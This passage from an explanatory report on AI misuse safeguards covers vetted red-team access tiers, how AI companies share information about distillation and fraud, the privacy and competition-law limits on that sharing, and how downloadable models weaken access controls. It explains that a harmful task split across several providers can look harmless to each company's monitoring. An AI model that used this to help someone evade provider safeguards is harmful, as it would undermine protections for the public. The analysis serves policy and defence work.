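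Small organisations carry more of the burden than large ones. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A skilled person working alone can't apply for that level. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest level within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made Red Team Access decisions take longer than that. None of the three companies has published how often approved users misuse their access or how many legitimate applicants it rejects.

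### What companies can tell each other

If the hobbyist asks each of the three questions at a different company, none of these checks puts them in one record. The companies have begun to share some information. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three firms exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities.

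Sharing information between companies can help with a large campaign, because one company can search its own records for a network address or payment card that another has connected to thousands of fraudulent accounts. A split task may leave no such evidence to share. If all three of the hobbyist's questions look harmless, no company has a reason to report the account that sent them.

The companies could search for matches among all their customers instead. A technique called private set intersection would let two companies find payment cards that appear in both their records without revealing the rest. But many people pay for more than one AI service, so most matches would be innocent. To discover the robot project, the companies would also have to compare what those people had asked, which would expose private conversations to competitors and be hard to justify under European data protection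 law.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly bans a programmer and the other companies copy its decision, she loses access to all of their models. Lantern, a programme that technology companies launched in 2023 to fight child abuse online, takes a better approach. Participants share clues such as usernames and links, but each company must investigate for itself before acting. In a trial, links from the file-storage company Mega led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. However, those links pointed to abusive material, and a well-divided AI task may contain no single harmful item to share.

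Competition law also matters, because these companies are rivals and would be exchanging information about customers. In 2014, US competition authorities advised that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law, but they were considering technical information such as virus signatures. A joint decision about whom to serve would be harder to defend, especially if the excluded customers are AI laboratories that compete with the companies. If the companies share evidence but each decides for itself, the legal risk is lower, and a wrongly accused customer may keep at least one service.

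### Models that need no account

Someone who downloads a model can use it without an account, an identity check or a monitor. The best downloadable models trail the strongest closed ones by some months, so restricting access delays the spread of an ability more than preventing it. That delay has already ended for some tasks, such as the hacking exercises that GLM-5 solved without help from a guarded model.

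A delay can still be useful. Google describes early access for defenders as "a vital adaptation window" in which they can secure their systems before attackers catch up. A delay is most useful in cybersecurity, where a few months may be enough to find and fix many flaws, though the fixes only help if people install them. A few months help less against a new biological threat, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

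Downloadable models also limit how much inconvenience a provider can justify. If an attacker can already do the whole task on a computer at home, asking every customer for a passport protects nobody from that attack. Strict checks are easiest to justify for abilities that only the newest closed models have, and a provider should relax them as those abilities become available elsewhere.
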